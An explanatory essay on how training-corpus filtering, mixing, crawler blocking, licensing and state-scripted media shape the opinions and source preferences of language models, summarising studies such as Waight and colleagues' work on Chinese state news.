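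Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, note that an ideal classifier of this kind gives document *x* the score

s(*x*) = p_ref(*x*) / (p_ref(*x*) + p_web(*x*))

where p_ref is how common such a document is among the reference texts and p_web is how common it is on the web. Suppose, as a simplified example, that official reports make up 2% of the reference texts and 0.1% of the web, while personal blogs make up 5% of the reference texts and 10% of the web. The reports score 0.02/0.021, or about 0.95, and the blogs score 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33. The reports win even though the reference set contains more blogs, because the score depends on how much more common a kind of text is in the reference set than on the web.

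The choice of reference texts therefore matters a lot. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Several later developers also used Wikipedia or books. The builders of DCLM, a widely used 2024 corpus, instead used explanations from a Reddit forum and answers written by GPT-4. This probably shifted what the filter selected from encyclopaedic prose towards helpful explanation.

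### Whose writing scores well

The best-known test of such a filter looked at GPT-3's filter, which is now mainly of historical interest. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. School newspapers make a useful test because they are all the same kind of publication, and the researchers could match each school to census data.

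Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Holding the other factors constant, each of the following went with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score:

- 14 percentage points more of the local population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of pupils

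These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. Opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered an opinion article's score by 5 points.

GPT-3's filter also did not distinguish reliable news from unreliable news. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from outlets with high ratings for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings, and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.085). The filter would probably not have excluded falsehoods that an institution, including a government, published in professional prose. Waight and colleagues found state-scripted news in a large filtered corpus.

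Newer filters work differently but also don't check accuracy. Developers often have a language model rate a sample of documents, then train a smaller model to imitate its ratings. Hugging Face tried four sets of rating instructions on its PDFs, and none covers accuracy. One set gives meeting reports and administrative documents two points out of five, research papers three, and instructions with detailed explanations five. A strict cut-off would remove a health ministry's meeting minutes and keep its patient leaflets. Hugging Face ultimately used these rating instructions only to remove spam.

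Hugging Face made its "educational" selection using instructions that reward material suitable for schoolchildren. Models trained on that selection did best on its tests, while instructions that reward advanced research worked hardly better than no filter. Hugging Face suspects this is because none of its tests requires expert knowledge. If so, the developer's choice of tests helps determine which institutions' texts get into the model, and school-level tests favour textbook publishers over research institutes.

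It isn't clear that the filters do what their designers intended. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on progressively stricter selections. The models generally got better at answering school science questions, but with most reference sets, strict filtering made them worse at predicting the reference texts. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, apparently a revised version of the same paper, adds that filtered web text can be better training material than the reference texts. The filters seem to work mostly by removing junk, so institutional text may get through simply because somebody has edited it.

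There is less recent evidence about which social groups' texts are left out. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still cites the high-school study on this point. Newer work examines the word lists and toxicity classifiers that developers use to remove obscene or hateful text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four of these filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a widely used list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Such a filter could easily remove pages published by a sexual-health clinic or a support group.

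Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences they checked that a filter had flagged. That figure may not hold for flagged text in general, because the researchers chose many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on.

### Mixing and repetition

Developers rarely train on each source in proportion to its size. They assign each one a share of the training run, so a model may train on a small, trusted source several times and on only part of a large one. OpenAI published these shares for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020). English Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the available text but 3% of the text used in training. On average, GPT-3 trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times and on the filtered web pages 0.44 times, so a sentence from Wikipedia appeared in training almost eight times as often as a sentence from one of those pages.

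An institution can therefore gain influence by getting its account into a source that developers repeat. It can also gain influence if its documents improve a model's test results. Hugging Face found that adding PDFs to filtered web pages produced better models than the web pages alone, which gives developers a reason to include official reports regardless of their opinion of the officials who issued them.

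### Publishers that keep crawlers out

A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a public file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied.

Many news publishers began using robots.txt files to bar AI companies' crawlers after OpenAI announced its own in August 2023. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. By May 2025, 48.3% of reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, compared with 3.1% of misinformation sites.

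Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found much the same in a sample of 3,668 outlets. Of the outlets rated high for factual accuracy, 55.4% disallowed OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Both studies took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources.

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites' robots.txt files also overstates the difference in access. Some sites block a crawler whatever their robots.txt file says. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the requests.

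Dewey Square Group, a Washington public affairs firm, found a similar pattern in a study of 153 US outlets. It did the study for PSG Consulting and the advocacy group Innovating for the Public Good, which both want AI regulated. Their press release, *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), reports that sites with very low accuracy ratings were about 90% accessible to AI crawlers, while highly rated sites were less than 50% accessible. It also reports that centre-left outlets were the most restrictive, but in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's larger sample, neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler far more often (58.0%) than left-leaning ones (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

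Publishers that sell their journalism have the most reason to block AI crawlers. Fletcher (2024), in *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers?*, found that the sites of established print publications were more likely to block them than those of broadcasters or online-only outlets. Paywalls also keep articles out of training data. *Infini-News* (2026), which describes a searchable version of Common Crawl's news archive, reports that the archive lacks paywalled articles and that its monthly article count drops noticeably from mid-2023. A state outlet that wants readers more than subscribers has little reason to block crawlers or use a paywall, though none of these studies reports figures for state outlets as a group.

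The corpora themselves show signs of change. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's 2020 and 2025 releases and found that the share of text from highly rated news sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. They don't claim that blocking caused the decline. Blocking also doesn't remove copies that Common Crawl already has. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 in FineWeb's educational subset came from sites that now bar Common Crawl's crawler from those same pages. A model's training data may therefore include more good reporting on 2019 than on 2025.

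Outside the news business, a web platform or hosting company often makes the decision to block for the publisher. Lawenda checked more than three million sites in five countries and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In the Czech Republic, 78% of these opt-outs came from settings that a platform or hosting company had switched on by default.

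### Licensing deals

Some publishers that block crawlers sell access instead. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring others, and they attribute this difference to licensing agreements. Dewey Square counted about a dozen major public deals covering more than 50 publications.

That is a tiny part of the world's press, mostly big national titles. A regional paper that blocks crawlers and has no deal drops out of new training data. Licensing also means different companies' models may learn from different newspapers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much difference this makes, because some deals cover showing articles in a chatbot's answers rather than training on them.

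### Corpora built from open licences

Other developers avoid copyright disputes by using only text that is out of copyright or under an open licence. Common Corpus, which Langlais and colleagues released through the French company Pleias, has about 2 trillion tokens. Its main sources include government documents and old books and newspapers. The Common Pile, described by Kandpal and colleagues in 2025, draws on 30 sources, including US patents, court opinions, parliamentary debates and research papers. Harvard's Institutional Books consists of 983,004 public-domain volumes from the university's library.

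Copyright law determines much of what these corpora include. US federal agencies hold no US copyright in what their staff write, and nobody owns the text of US court opinions, so both kinds of text are free to use. The corpora exclude the work of most living novelists and commercial newspapers. Public bodies' texts therefore make up a much larger share of the corpora than they would of a random sample of what people read.

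Old texts often contain outdated beliefs. Victorian medical manuals recommend treatments that doctors have since abandoned, and many books of the period assume that some races are inferior. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett et al., 2024) describes a filter built to screen public-domain text for discrimination based on race, sex, religion and disability. Such a filter will probably miss dangerous medical advice that is politely worded, such as a wrong dose of mercury.

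Official text has different faults. A court opinion gives the judge's version of the facts, and its wording stays just as confident after a higher court has overruled it. A patent describes an invention in the words of the applicant, who has an interest in getting it approved, and examiners don't usually test whether the invention works. Lawyers and engineers know to allow for this, but training a model to predict the next word treats these documents like any other text.

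### Institutions that write with AI

Institutions now use language models to write some of the text that later models will learn from. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang and colleagues studied 537,413 corporate and 15,919 United Nations press releases, among other documents, from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated that by late 2024, language models had written or modified up to 24% of the text in the corporate releases and nearly 14% in the UN ones.

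Their method relies on words that models use more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences that people write and 5% of sentences that models write. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in this year's press releases, the models' share is about (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%. The researchers combined many words in this way. The method estimates the share for a whole collection but can't identify which releases a model wrote, and it may go wrong if people start to imitate chatbots' writing.

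Newspapers also publish AI-generated text. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell and colleagues ran an AI detector called Pangram on 186,000 articles that US newspapers published online in summer 2025. The detector classified about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the detector, so an independent check would be welcome.

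Some machine-written official text was already in training corpora by 2019. Dodge and colleagues, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), found that the largest single source in C4, a popular corpus from that year, was Google's patent site, which included machine-translated patents. But a translation starts from something a person wrote. If a press officer asks a chatbot to draft a statement, the chatbot's tendencies can enter the next corpus under the ministry's name. Quality filters are unlikely to remove such text, and those that use GPT-4's answers as examples of good writing may even select for it. The share of a corpus that comes from government websites will then no longer show how much of it government officials wrote.

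## How does a skew in the text become a skew in the answers?

A document in the training corpus influences a model only by changing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. One press release changes these probabilities very little, but thousands of similar documents can change them a lot. In a simple case, the total effect is easy to calculate.

### Why a model copies the mix of its sources

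Suppose many documents in the corpus contain the words "the government's response to the flood was", and a fraction *p* of them continue with something favourable. If the model gives favourable continuations a probability of *q*, its average loss at that point is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

The average loss is lowest when *q*, the probability the model predicts, equals *p*, the share in the corpus. If 54% of the continuations are favourable, a model that predicts 54% has an average loss of 0.69. A model that predicts 90% has an average loss of 1.12, because its loss is so large on the 46% that are unfavourable. Training therefore pushes the model to match the corpus.

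When the documents come from several sources, the model matches a weighted sum:

P(favourable) = Σ *wₛ* *pₛ*

where *wₛ* is the share of the documents on the topic that source *s* supplies, and *pₛ* is the share of those that are favourable. Suppose a ministry supplies 25% of the documents about its flood response, and 95% of them are favourable, compared with 40% of everyone else's. The blend is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.40, or about 54% favourable. Without the ministry it would be 40%.

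If each of the ministry's documents appears three times, perhaps because newspapers reworded them or the developer repeated the source, the ministry's share rises to 50% and the blend to about 68%. If each appears eight times, the blend rises to 80%. GPT-3's training used a sentence from Wikipedia roughly eight times as often as a sentence from an ordinary web page.

The weights also depend on the question. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so documents that resemble the question count for more. If the ministry supplies 60% of the text about the flood in the national language, the blend in that language is 73%. In a language where the ministry publishes almost nothing, the blend stays close to 40%. Asking the same question in two languages can therefore reveal a source's influence.

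The sum describes how often each kind of answer comes out. If a purely pretrained model were asked the question 100 times, it would give about 54 favourable answers and 46 unfavourable ones, rather than 100 mildly favourable ones.

### What the weighted sum leaves out

Real models don't follow the sum exactly, and some of the departures favour institutions. The most important probably comes from fixed phrasing. Suppose the ministry's 25% of documents all call the response "swift and effective", while the other 75% are split evenly among ten different descriptions, each starting with a different word. "Swift" then has a probability of 25%, and each of its rivals has 7.5%. Chatbots often make the likelier words likelier still before picking one. If the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, "swift" rises to about 53%. If it always picks the most probable word,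 it produces the ministry's phrase every time.

The same arithmetic can make a model look more truthful than it is. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers a corpus in which half the answers to a question are correct and the rest are split among *N* different errors. A model that only copies frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/*N*, so the correct answer beats every error in a one-to-one comparison. When the study removed this advantage, a small model (86 million parameters) still gave the truth a higher probability than random errors 59.0% of the time, while even smaller models did no better than chance. So models may do somewhat better than copy the mix. But according to the study, this could fail when the errors are consistent with each other, as an institution's often are because its staff work from the same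 briefing.

A model trained on many exact copies of a passage may memorise it, so that it completes a slogan when given the first few words. Fifty rewordings of a message are less likely to make the model repeat it word for word, but they may do more to shape its answers to questions that are worded differently.

The amount of text each source supplies also matters, particularly in small languages. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that models learn facts from a minor part of the training mixture in jumps rather than gradually, once the facts' frequency passes a threshold that depends on the size of the model. A local newspaper that supplies 5% of the text on a subject may therefore contribute much less than 5% of what the model knows about it. If a language has one big official news agency and a few small independent papers, the agency could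 be the only source above the threshold.

Finally, the sum doesn't record who said what. Where a document names its publisher, a model can learn that ministries speak well of themselves, and can write like a ministry if someone asks it to. But corpus builders often keep the body of an article without the masthead that names its publisher, and people who ask a chatbot about a flood don't usually specify whose view they want. The model then answers confidently from a blend of sources, without attributing the views to any of them.

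### Political leaning in corpora and in models

If the weighted sum is roughly right, a model's opinions should resemble those in its corpus. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for OLMo 2, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose training data researchers can inspect. The study randomly sampled 200,000 to 300,000 documents from each pretraining corpus and also examined two of OLMo 2's post-training datasets. A language model labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

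| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Late pretraining | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| SFT-mix | Post-training (example replies) | 1.5% | 0.12% | 12 |
| DPO-mix | Post-training (preferences) | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

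There were 2.3 to 12 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, but the figure of 12 comes from post-training data with very little political content. In the pretraining corpora, the ratio was never much above 3.

Even those ratios may be too high. The classifier was right 75% of the time on 4,434 news articles that people had labelled. It called 14.1% of the neutral articles left-leaning and 5.5% of them right-leaning. More than 90% of each corpus is neutral, so even a much lower error rate on ordinary web pages could account for many of the documents labelled as political. If the errors there split in the same proportion, they alone would produce about 2.6 left-leaning labels for every right-leaning one, almost exactly the ratio in the pretraining corpora.

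Ceron and colleagues also checked for a lean without using the classifier. They counted documents from news outlets of known leaning and corrected for the fact that about 74% of the outlets on their list lean left. Left-leaning outlets supplied 59.3% of these documents in Dolma, 62% in RefinedWeb and 65.3% in Dolmino, or between 1.5 and 1.9 documents for each one from a right-leaning outlet. The lean is probably real, but smaller than the headline ratios suggest.

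The skew also varies by subject. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, a corpus used to train several older Google models, and found strong progressive leanings on subjects such as abortion and gender equality but a rough balance on economics. Ceron and colleagues found more opposition than support for free-market policies among the political documents in Dolma (13% versus 5%). The difference could come from the corpora or from how the two teams classified the documents.

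Left-leaning and right-leaning text came from different kinds of publisher. Blogs were the largest source of political text overall. Among the most common websites in Dolma, they supplied 17% of the right-leaning documents and 12% of the left-leaning ones, while well-known news outlets supplied 7% and 11%. *The Guardian* and *HuffPost* were the main left-leaning sources, while right-leaning text came more from online communities such as FreeRepublic than from established titles such as *The Telegraph*. In Dolmino, which its developers filtered more strictly for quality, news outlets supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents and only 1% of the right-leaning ones. A filter that selects for professional prose could easily have this effect without anyone intending it. Government websites contributed little political text on either side. The researchers couldn't do this analysis for The Pile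 because its records don't include the documents' source websites.

To measure the models' opinions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement to the models in 72 versions, 30 times each, and scored the answers as

(*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* and *D* are the numbers of agreements and disagreements. They scored documents in the same way, from the numbers supporting and opposing a policy, and then compared models with their training data across eight broad policy issues. The average correlation was 0.87. It was highest for the post-trained versions of OLMo 2 (up to 0.93) and lowest for Pythia (0.63, which wasn't statistically significant).

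The correlation of 0.87 is weaker evidence that the data caused the opinions than it seems, because it rests on only eight issues. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.98, and even that is too narrow because the issues aren't independent. People who want more welfare spending tend to want more environmental protection too, so the eight points may amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence.

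A bigger problem is that the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.97 to 0.99, so OLMo 2's opinions would match Falcon 2's corpus about as well as they match its own. The match between a model's opinions and its corpus can't show that the particular corpus made any difference, and a third factor could account for it. For example, if the people who write post-training examples hold much the same opinions as the people who write web pages, the models would resemble the web even if pretraining had no effect on their politics.

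In the study's one clear mismatch, OLMo 2's pretrained version favoured an open foreign policy, while its pretraining documents leaned slightly against one. The researchers found that the statements mostly concerned the European Union, while the documents covered topics like Guantanamo and the war in Ukraine. Categories this broad can hide a disagreement and can probably also create a false agreement.

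Ceron and colleagues say that their correlation doesn't establish cause. Doing so requires changing the text while holding everything else fixed, as Waight and colleagues did when they trained a model further on Chinese news.

### Does post-training remove the skew?

Most people never use a purely pretrained model, so a skew from pretraining matters only if it survives post-training. One common method of post-training uses a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then gives any answer a score, *r*. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely while keeping the chatbot fairly close to the pretrained model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this procedure aims for. The new probability of answer *y* to question *x* is

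π_new(*y* | *x*) = π_old(*y* | *x*) × exp(β *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

where β sets how strongly the scores count and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. If all the favourable answers get one score and all the unfavourable ones another, this simplifies to

log-odds after = log-odds before + β × (difference in score)

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the favourable share divided by the unfavourable share. The ministry's 54% corresponds to log-odds of 0.15. If the raters care only about politeness, and both kinds of answer are equally polite, the scores don't differ and the 54% survives intact. If β times the difference is 2, the favourable share rises to 90%. If it is −2, the share falls to 14%. Post-training can therefore preserve a skew, magnify it or reverse it, depending on whether the raters' choices have anything to do with the subject.

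Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, observed much the same thing in practice. They post-trained four pretrained models and repeatedly tested them on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. The first step, in which a model imitates example replies, changed the models' opinions quickly. Two datasets shifted one small model's answers on immigration in different ways, though neither was built to teach opinions on the subject. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, raised the model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, raised its share of answers in favour of immigration by 15 points.

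The next step, training on people's or models' preferences, changed the models' opinions little. In the two popular preference datasets the researchers used, the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style and rarely in opinion. When the researchers built a dataset whose paired answers took opposite sides, one training method shifted the models' opinions substantially, but another, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, still barely changed them.

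Bhatia and colleagues didn't test how much of the models' opinions came from pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this for a different kind of bias by swapping the post-training data of two models, OLMo and T5. They post-trained the pretrained version of each model on OLMo's instructions (Tulu-2) and, separately, on T5's (Flan). They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random settings, which gave 12 models.

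They then tested every model for 32 cognitive biases, the errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. In the anchoring test, for example, the model chooses how much of a budget to allocate, with or without first reading a question that mentions 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias scores than models post-trained on the same instructions, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining than from post-training. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly distinct and about 0 when they overlap completely. Grouping by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping by instructions gave 0.028 and random grouping gave 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had post-trained.

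This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, because the researchers controlled which model got which instructions. But a silhouette score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a lot. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design as well as in their corpora, and "pretraining" here includes all of these differences. Most importantly, the experiment tested cognitive biases, not institutional ones. A model might learn to anchor on numbers from almost any human writing, but it has to learn a good opinion of a particular ministry from text about that ministry, and a few thousand post-training examples could plausibly outweigh that text.

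The reward models used in post-training can also carry a skew from pretraining. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of that model's values. They used reward models to score possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma scored words about relationships, such as "love", higher than those built on Meta's Llama did. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained models.

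They then trained their own reward models on identical preference data. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed with more data and had largely disappeared after about 100,000 preference pairs. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after that much training. So a reward model used to correct a pretrained model may share some of its faults, particularly if both come from the same family.

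The best evidence on the other side is about how models judge countries. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese developers. They wrote 79 short scenarios in which two countries clash, such as when one shoots down the other's military aircraft. They asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They based their main results on the 31 scenarios where the two answers were usually consistent.

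Bladon and Bent's scores are in log-odds, so 0 is neutral and 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 (roughly even odds) before post-training to 2.91 (about 18 to 1) after it. After post-training, all three Western developers' models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese developers' models had moved towards it. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training.

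For Qwen, that is hard to dispute. As a general claim it goes too far:

- Six out of seven models moving in the expected direction could easily be chance (*p* = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.
- The test covers small models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and leaves out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where Chinese official text is likely to be most distinctive.
- A pretrained model might have a preference that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't rule this out.

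Their own figures also give some evidence that pretraining matters. When they switched the scenarios from English to Chinese, all seven pretrained models became more favourable to China, by 0.06 to 0.81. If each model were equally likely to move either way, all seven would move in the same direction only one time in 64. The weighted sum predicts this kind of shift. But most of the shifts are small, and the translations imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which may have brought out Xinhua's views more than an ordinary question in Chinese would.

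On present evidence, post-training decides the answer when its examples or raters take a side, and pretraining has more influence when they don't. Outsiders can't easily tell which case applies to a given question. Developers probably give some thought to how their chatbots discuss China and America, but they are much less likely to have written examples about a provincial government's flood defences, so answers about those should stay closer to the pretraining corpus. OLMo 2 fits this pattern. Its pretrained version already leaned the same way as the finished model on most issues, and post-training mainly made its answers stronger and more consistent.

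### Preferences among named sources

A model that can't tell where it learned something may still react to a publisher's name when it sees one, as it does whenever a chatbot retrieves web pages. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for preferences between sources. In one experiment, each model saw two versions of a news story, with the same meaning but attributed to different outlets, and chose which met higher journalistic standards. A model with no preference would choose each outlet half the time. Several models instead had strong and consistent favourites, and those models tended to rank the outlets similarly. The smallest models had much weaker preferences.

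Some of the models' preferences for particular sources are sensible. When recommending research papers, models chose those labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was health, but only 19% if it was computer vision. Other preferences are harder to defend. One model chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its social media handle.

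Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 news events, with one article per event from each of three outlets: one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when the outlets' names were visible than when they were hidden. When the researchers swapped the names, the models' choices shifted with them, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. A test that recorded only which articles the models chose could therefore make a preference for certain publishers look like a preference for certain opinions. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

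It isn't clear where these preferences come from. The researchers counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining corpora, but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while the BBC and CNN had low counts but ranked high. Pretraining could still be the source, because the counts include articles that accuse an outlet of having no standards. On the weighted-sum account, the preferences depend on the share of mentions that are favourable, which the researchers didn't measure. Post-training plays some part, since two models built from the same version of Llama have markedly different preferences.

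Models also respond to the type of institution, even when the institution is invented. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory facts about invented people and places, and attributed each fact to an invented source. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals or social media users. An agency such as the civil registry of a made-up town has no track record, so the models must have been reacting to the kind of name it had.

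That is a reasonable rule for judging a date of birth, but a much worse one for judging whether the agency did its job well. It was also easy to override. All 13 models switched to favouring a social media user's claim when the researchers showed it twice and the government's once, although the second copy came from the same account and added no information.

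## Does state control of the media change what chatbots say?

It probably does, and the best evidence comes from China. In six studies published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight and colleagues looked for state-scripted news in a training corpus, checked whether commercial models had learned it, and measured how it changed a model's answers. They then looked for the same effect in commercial models, first in Chinese and then in the languages of 37 other countries.

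### State-scripted news in a training corpus

Chinese newspapers sometimes print articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body has scripted. An earlier project identified 530,694 such articles from 2012 to 2022. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. They call both sets state-coordinated media.

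Researchers searched for text from state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl with about 189 million Chinese documents. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. More than 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the term. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

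Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches include those of Xinhua (the state news agency), a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matches were pages that contained a passage from an official article, or the stock phrases that officials use, rather than reprints. In UC San Diego's account of the study, a researcher describes "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages". A developer who blocked every official site would therefore miss most of the matching documents.

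The study's most quoted comparison is that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common in CulturaX as Chinese Wikipedia. This understates Wikipedia's presence, because it counts every page that repeats official wording but only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the state's, the ratio fell to about 12. If a developer gave Chinese Wikipedia the eightfold boost that English Wikipedia got in GPT-3's training, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. That is still a lot of state-coordinated text, but a developer's choices about how to mix training data matter as much as the raw count.

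However, 1.64% is probably too low an estimate of all the text the state influences, because the two collections cover only some of what officials script or select. Waight and colleagues found higher match rates when they searched for Xinhua articles and transcripts of the main state television news, though much of that material is ordinary reporting.

### Phrases that models know by heart

OpenAI and Anthropic may train on text quite different from CulturaX, so the second study tested their models directly. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something very close to the last ten.

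The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They completed ordinary web phrases, many of which were boilerplate such as copyright notices, no more often. By a standard measure of unpredictability, the state phrases were, if anything, harder to guess than the web phrases, which matters because a model can sometimes guess the end of a slogan it hasn't seen.

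This is good evidence that the models trained on state-coordinated wording. The researchers chose unusually common and distinctive phrases, so the result doesn't mean that the models memorised 3% to 10% of Chinese state media. The result also isn't evidence of the models' opinions, since a model can memorise a slogan and still criticise the party that wrote it.

### Adding state news to a model's training

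To find out whether the text changes opinions, Waight and colleagues gave a model more of it. They used Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, which had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in topic, year and length
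- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX that didn't match state-coordinated media

Each version then received the same post-training in English and answered 144 questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of a version that had received no extra Chinese text.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The difference could be large, as the answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show:

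| Extra training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| 64,000 ordinary web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted state-media articles | No, it has a hybrid system |
| 64,000 scripted articles | No, it is a democracy |

The effect spread to other languages and was strongest in those that share written characters with simplified Chinese. It was large in traditional Chinese and Japanese and somewhat smaller in Korean. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones. This fits the idea that a model relies most on text that resembles the question.

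An anonymous reviewer for *Nature* objected that the result was unsurprising, because the researchers had trained a small model on almost nothing but propaganda. Commercial models are trained on such text mixed with a great deal of neutral and critical writing. The reviewer has a point about the size of the effect, because scripted articles made up all of the extra training in one version of the experiment but are a small part of any real corpus, and text that comes late in training influences models more. Waight and colleagues accept that they can't say how closely the experiment resembles the way companies train their models.

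But the objection doesn't affect the comparison between the three kinds of text, because the model saw them in the same amounts and at the same stage. Scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on similar topics, so something about the scripting must matter. Waight and colleagues also found the effect in a newer model, Llama 3.1.

### Asking in Chinese and in English

If commercial models absorbed the same material, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, then asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable, without telling them which was originally in Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3%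 of the time. For other questions, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't have picked questions based on the results.

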